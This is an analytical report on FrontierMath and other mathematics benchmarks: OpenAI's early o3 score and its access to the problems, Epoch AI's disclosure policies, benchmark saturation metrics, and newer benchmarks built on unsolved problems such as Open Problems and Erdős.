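OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The drop from 25% is consistent with an inflated original score, but it has several other possible explanations, some of which were visible before the test.

The released o3 was a different model from the one OpenAI had previewed in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, the organisation behind a set of abstract visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. The amount of computation may also have differed. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, the December preview scored 76% with limited computation and 88% without the limit, so computation alone can change a score considerably.

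Epoch AI, which took no part in OpenAI's runs, also suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or a different set of problems. An earlier version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, and Epoch AI's tests used 290. The change of problems can't fully explain the difference in scores, because a model that solved about 45 of the 180 would still score more than 15% on a set of 290 that included all 180, even if it failed every added problem.

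The most useful evidence is a comment by Glazer on the announcements of o3 and o3-mini, a smaller model. Each announcement gave two FrontierMath scores, one of at most 10% and the other of at least 25%. o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch AI's own test, close to the lower figure. Glazer did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher scores, but said the possibilities included tools, scaffolding, majority voting and extreme amounts of computation. He was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model.

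Epoch AI's 10% for o3 roughly matches a figure OpenAI itself gave in December. Memorisation would be an odd explanation for the gap between these figures and OpenAI's 25.2%, because a model that had memorised the answers should not need an expensive method to produce them. The 25.2% was probably a real result of that method, but OpenAI compared it with the 2% that other models had scored under different conditions. That comparison exaggerated the improvement, regardless of OpenAI's access to the problems.

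### Scores on the held-out problems

Epoch AI's later tests of OpenAI's models are a more direct check of whether access to the solutions raises scores. If it does, a model should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI produced all the results below, using v1 of the benchmark.

| Model and problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|
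| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, solved in either of two runs (autumn 2025) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 (early 2026) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 (early 2026) | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro did much better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what would be expected if OpenAI's access had inflated the model's score. Epoch AI notes that the difference is not statistically significant. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, an exact test gives about a 7% probability of a gap at least this extreme in either direction.

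With 48 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the sample is too small to detect a five-point advantage or rule one out with any confidence. It is more informative about large effects. If access had added 20 points on Tier 4, the expected result would be a 20-point lead on OpenAI's 28 problems. The actual result was a 30-point deficit, more than three standard errors below that.

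That argument assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard and equally free of errors. The held-out problems may be easier. GPT-5 Pro's results also fit that explanation, but they add little evidence because they come from the same 48 problems. Epoch AI also later corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If more of the faulty problems were among OpenAI's 28, that alone would have lowered the score on those 28.

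On Tiers 1–3 the gap is reversed, with GPT-5.4 Pro scoring ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had (standard error about 7.5 points). Besiroglu and colleagues state that Epoch AI chose at random which solutions to withhold, which makes this the fairer comparison. The true effect could be anything from a small disadvantage to an advantage of about 25 points, so these results neither show inflation nor rule it out. They also can't measure any benefit from studying the questions, because OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems. Only Tier 4 can test for that, because Epoch AI withheld statements there as well.

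None of this applies to o3's 2024 score. The held-out set was unfinished when OpenAI announced the score, and outside researchers can't test the model that achieved it because OpenAI released a different one.

### Disclosure and access rules since 2025

In its January 2025 clarification, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they joined, and to publish such arrangements without waiting for complaints. By then, OpenAI had commissioned the harder problems that became Tier 4. Epoch AI kept 20 of these problems entirely to itself, which largely meets Romer's objection to the original held-out set.

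OpenAI still has privileged access to Tiers 1–4, but Epoch AI now discloses it. On its page for the corrected Tier 4, Epoch AI states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. It has also disclosed smaller arrangements. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Epoch AI reported the payment and said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would have published the results whatever they were.

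Epoch AI changed the ownership arrangement for its next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched as a pilot in early 2026 with a grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The questions are public and nobody knows the answers, so there are no solutions to leak. Epoch AI keeps the verifiers private. These are the programs that check whether a proposed solution works. It sells access to them and has committed to granting that access uniformly and never exclusively. If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem.

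Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch AI alone owns this benchmark, and that OpenAI was the only buyer of verifier access when the full version launched in July 2026. OpenAI was still the only buyer in September. Any competitor can now buy the same access, which was not true of Tiers 1–4, but until one does, only OpenAI can check thousands of attempts automatically.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, has no such restriction. Its 68 unsolved problems come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and models write computer-checked proofs in the programming language Lean. Epoch AI has published the problems and all the code for running the test, so any developer can reproduce a score. Because the test is public, solutions will eventually enter training data. Epoch AI therefore drops the problems that someone solved before a model's training data ends, and compares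 all models on the rest.

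## How long a mathematics benchmark stays useful, and the turn to unsolved problems

Scores on MATH took about three and a half years from the first results to pass 90%. Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, took 14 months. The times in the table are measured from each test's release, except for the AIME, which is measured from when OpenAI adopted the exam as its headline mathematics test.

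| Benchmark | Clock starts | Best score at the start | First score above 90%, or a high score short of it | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 94.8%, o1, September 2024 (OpenAI) | 3.5 years |
| AIME | September 2024 | 74.4% | 91.7%, o4-mini, May 2025 (MathArena) | 8 months |
| Omni-MATH | October 2024 | 60.5% | 89.9%, Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026 (Ballon and colleagues) | 15 months, still short of 90% |
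| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | at most 2% | 87% on v2, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (Epoch AI) | 19 months, still short of 90% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% on v2, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (OpenAI) | 14 months |

These lifetimes depend a good deal on how they are measured. If each year's AIME counts as a new test, the 2026 exam lasted at most three months, from February to GPT-5.5's 97% in May. If the best of 1,000 answers counts, o1 was already above 90% on the day OpenAI adopted the exam. Omni-MATH's figure depends on the judge model, since Omni-Judge gave Gemini 3 Pro only 83.4%. For Tier 4, the date depends on a single problem. henry puts Fable 5, a model from June, at 90.2%, which would make Astra the second model to pass 90%.

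Probably no model could have scored 90% on the first version of FrontierMath, because about a third of the problems seem to have had fatal errors. The benchmark's start date is also debatable, because the label of the 290-problem private set in Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) is dated 28 February 2025, more than three months after the announcement.

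A test does little to show which model is better when every model scores near zero, so its useful life can also reasonably be counted from when models solve a fair share of the problems. Scores on Tiers 1–3 rose from 29% in October 2025 to 87% in June 2026, and scores on Tier 4 rose from 31% in January 2026 to 97.6% in September. Each rise took eight months, though the corrections in v2 account for part of the rise. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks in general tend to saturate within one to three years.

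Experts expected FrontierMath to last longer. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist whom Epoch AI interviewed for the launch, thought the problems would remain beyond AI for at least several years. Epoch AI thought some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved for decades, but AI solved the last one after 14 months. These forecasts were based on how hard the problems are for people. Forecasts that extended recent scores did better. The MathArena team expected numerical-answer competitions to saturate as early as 2026, and Epoch AI projected 70% on Tiers 1–3 by the middle of that year. But this method depends on choosing the right trend, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who extended the trend in scores with model size, concluded that 40% on MATH was out of practical reach.

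### A saturation index for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for the properties that make a benchmark last. They collected 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly from developers' own reports and highly cited papers, and measured how tightly the top five models cluster on each. Let s₁ and s₅ be the scores of the first and fifth models and n the number of problems. Then

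R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

and the saturation index is exp(−R²). R is the gap between the two models divided by its standard error, except that √n stands where the usual formula has n. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when it is large. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

On a test of 500 problems, √n is about 22. If the first model scores 97% and the fifth 95%, the standard error is 5.9 points, R is 0.34 and the index is 0.89. If they score 60% and 40%, R is 1.37 and the index is 0.16.

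Akhtar and colleagues used the square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it makes 500 problems count as only 22. With the ordinary formula, the 97% and 95% models would be 1.6 standard errors apart and the index would be 0.07, which is low. When the team used the ordinary formula for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band (there are five). This makes the index better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring one saturated.

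The formula also has no term for how close the scores are to the ceiling. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026, one model had solved 2 of the 68 problems and the other four had solved none. The formula gives these scores an index of 0.78, although almost the whole test remained unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

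By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those over five years old. That trend is not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression on all the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. Part of the size effect follows from the formula, because more problems mean a smaller standard error. The same scores of 97% and 95% on the 5,000 problems of the full MATH test would give 0.69, just under the threshold.

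Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit. It is better evidence that privacy alone doesn't prevent saturation than that privacy has no effect. FrontierMath is consistent with this, since Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems unpublished and models still saturated Tier 4. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

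### Why a harder test does not last longer

Writing harder problems after models saturate a benchmark postpones saturation, but the Epoch Capabilities Index shows why this does not by itself lengthen the period in which the test is informative.

The index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, including models that nobody has run on the same tests. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

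score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model with ability far below the benchmark's difficulty scores about zero, one at exactly that difficulty scores 50%, and one far above it scores close to 100%. Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together from existing results, at first for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. If one group of models was tested on MATH and FrontierMath and another only on FrontierMath, Epoch AI can use the FrontierMath results to place both groups on the same scale.

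Suppose a benchmark is informative while the best models score between 10% and 90%. The curve gives 10% when a(C − D) is −2.2 and 90% when it is +2.2, so capability has to rise by 4.4/a to cross the range. If the best models gain r points of capability a year, then

useful life = 4.4 / (a × r) years.

How long a test stays useful therefore does not depend on its difficulty, D. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. At the recent pace, a test whose informative range covers 14 points stays useful for a year. Making every problem 14 points harder would delay the useful period by a year without lengthening it. At 6 points a year, either version would have lasted two years and four months.

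To last longer a test needs a smaller slope, and the slope depends mainly on how much its problems differ from one another. If they are all equally hard, a model that can solve one can soon solve the rest. If they range from easy to very hard, the score climbs gradually. Let s be the standard deviation of the problems' difficulties, and let σ stand for the luck involved in solving any one problem, measured in the same units. The informative range is then roughly

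2.5 × √(s² + σ²).

With σ = 3 and s = 4, this is 12.5 points, or about 11 months at the recent pace. Doubling s to 8 gives 21 points, or about 18 months. Adding the same amount to every problem's difficulty changes neither s nor σ. Epoch AI likewise observes that benchmarks with shallow curves can separate models over a wider range.

FrontierMath's tiers may be an example. In autumn 2025 the best scores were 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 13% on Tier 4, but by June 2026 Fable 5 scored about the same on both. Progress on Tier 4 started later and caught up, as would be expected for a narrow band of hard problems. The comparison is rough, because different models set the autumn records and the June scores are for v2 of the benchmark.

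When a test's problems vary widely in difficulty, most of them are too easy or too hard for the best models at any given time, so only a few help to distinguish between those models. A test meant to last therefore needs more problems, and each research-level problem takes a specialist weeks to write.

A single number also simplifies a model's capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 on the general index, 170 on a version built from mathematics tests and 164 on one built from software tests. The index also depends on its component benchmarks, and it could not distinguish between models that had saturated all of them.

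### Is benchmarking itself running out?

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, declared the usual kind of reasoning benchmark obsolete. Such benchmarks use text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in a few hours. Burnham thinks benchmarks can remain useful if their designers give up at least one of four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, or the assumption that human experts do better than the model. To test models on more than text, his team photographed the parts of an IKEA product and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%. Giving up any of the four features takes more time and money than building the usual kind of benchmark.

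On an Epoch AI podcast, Anson Ho put the pessimistic case to Burnham and to Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch. New tests can cost millions of dollars, many last only months, and models may solve them before the designers finish. Adamczewski said models had saturated many of the early tasks in MirrorCode, his set of large programming projects, before he released it. He was also less sure than Burnham that high scores mean much outside the test. In 2020, he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to affect the economy far more than such models did.

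Burnham replied that GPQA had lasted about two years through a period of fast progress, that benchmark budgets can grow with AI companies' revenue, and that even a test that models saturate on the day of release is informative, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. That last point is fair, but such a test only measures progress up to its release. It can't show which of next year's models is better, and developers moved away from MATH for that reason.

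Giving up easy grading has not delayed saturation much so far. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests models on problems that researchers have solved but not yet published, and experts grade the written proofs. First Proof (2026) reports that in October the best system, a scaffold called ProofCouncil built on Astra, solved 9 of 10 problems. Astra alone solved 7, at a total cost of $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The graders did find weaknesses that an answer checker would miss. Only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations. First Proof uses new problems in every round, but as with the AIME, that does not prevent saturation.

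### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Burnham's fourth route is to ask questions that no human has answered. Epoch AI tried this with FrontierMath: Open Problems, which started with 14 problems in January 2026 and grew to 50 in July.

The benchmark has no official answers to compare against, so it uses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One task was to find a polynomial of degree 23 with integer coefficients whose symmetries form the group M23. A computer can quickly test any polynomial that a model proposes, but a blind search would be hopeless. Other problems require a method that works for every whole number. A program then runs the method on large numbers for which nobody has a construction, and success is strong evidence of a general solution, though not a proof. Mathematicians also rate each problem's importance in advance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough".

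AI first solved one of FrontierMath's unsolved problems in early 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the problem, a conjecture about hypergraphs that the mathematician Will Brian had published with Paul Larson in 2019 and had tried several times to settle. Two outside users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian planned to publish it. In Epoch AI's scaffold, three other models also solved the problem at least some of the time.

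In July, Epoch AI removed that problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. In March it had removed another problem with an AI-generated solution, because no solution would have been publishable in its own right. Rating the problems beforehand was supposed to prevent people from deciding that a result was unimportant once a machine had found it. The July decision is reasonably defensible, since Epoch AI's criteria for the lowest tier require a problem to be at least ten years old, and this one was seven. But the episode shows how uncertain even specialists' ratings are.

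The current count of AI solutions depends on how credit is assigned. On 11 August Epoch AI recorded the M23 problem as solved by humans, because its solvers could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. The next day it provisionally credited AI with a Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places), found by three people working with Claude. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for results that people had actively directed but that would probably not exist without AI. It moved several problems into that category and recommended counting them as AI solutions when only two categories are available. The benchmark has no percentage score, and solved problems leave the active set.

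The benchmark's maximum achievable score is also unknown. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could accept. The programs can also fail, and two problems were removed in July because their programs might not have recognised a correct solution. One was the knot-theory problem that Epoch AI had used in January to illustrate a breakthrough.

The larger limitation is that most of mathematics doesn't involve producing an object that a computer can check. Dan Romik, a mathematician on the editorial board, noted in comments published by Epoch AI that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would suit the format and a proof would not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the help of internal Claude models. Romik had correctly predicted that AI would produce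 at least one dramatic result within a year, but he had wrongly expected AI breakthroughs to be mostly counterexamples and rare objects.

### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős requires a proof in Lean instead of a checkable object, so it can include general statements. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Paul Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were open in August 2026. The chosen problems became 68 conjectures in Lean. A model can either prove or disprove a conjecture, so the benchmark still works if a conjecture is false. A checker confirms that the submission proves or disproves exactly the original statement without extra assumptions.

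Companies announce their AI models' successes on open problems but seldom report failures, costs or human help. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) was meant to provide better evidence. Each model makes one attempt at every conjecture, with no human guidance and a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. In the first run, Astra solved two conjectures, for a score of 3%, while two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude Fable models solved none. This difference is too small to establish that Astra was better.

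Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and repeated attempts, spending over $220,000 in total, and the number of solved conjectures rose to five. Astra solved two of them on every attempt and the other three on only some attempts, and each solution to those three cost more than $300. It failed two to five times on most of the remaining conjectures. A bigger budget would therefore have raised the 3% only slightly.

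The Lean requirement probably lowers scores as well. An OpenAI model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, largely because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, or 25%, by 29 October. Many of the solutions came on 6 October, when OpenAI published a large batch of results from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The 25% combines all solvers and all budgets, so it is not a benchmark score, and comparing it with the 3% does not show how much models improved in two months.

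*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems with results in OpenAI's batch, out of about 4,000 the model attempted. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. A test like Open Problems would have missed most of the general theorems, and a test that accepts only Lean proofs would have missed more than half of the results.

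### What unsolved problems measure, and how they wear out

A closed-answer test shows whether a model can reach a result that the test's author already knows. Solving an unsolved problem contributes to mathematics, and a correct solution cannot be marked wrong because of an error in an answer key. A fixed list of such problems also lets readers see how often models fail, but it does not show whether the idea behind a solution was new. Bloom expects that experts will have to read the solutions to judge this, which could take years for some results.

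An unsolved problem stops being a useful test of discovery once its proof is published, because a model could then repeat the proof from its training data. As of 29 October this had not affected FrontierMath Erdős, because the training data of every model tested ended by June 2026, before anyone had solved any of its conjectures.

Epoch AI's filter, which drops conjectures solved before a model's training data ends, also removes earlier successes from the score. For a model trained on data up to November 2026, the filter would remove all 17 solved conjectures, including both of Astra's. Astra's score would fall from 3% to 0% (0 out of 51), the same as the models it beat. The remaining problems would also be harder on average, because no one had managed to solve them. A newer model could then score lower than Astra's original 3% and still be better at mathematics.
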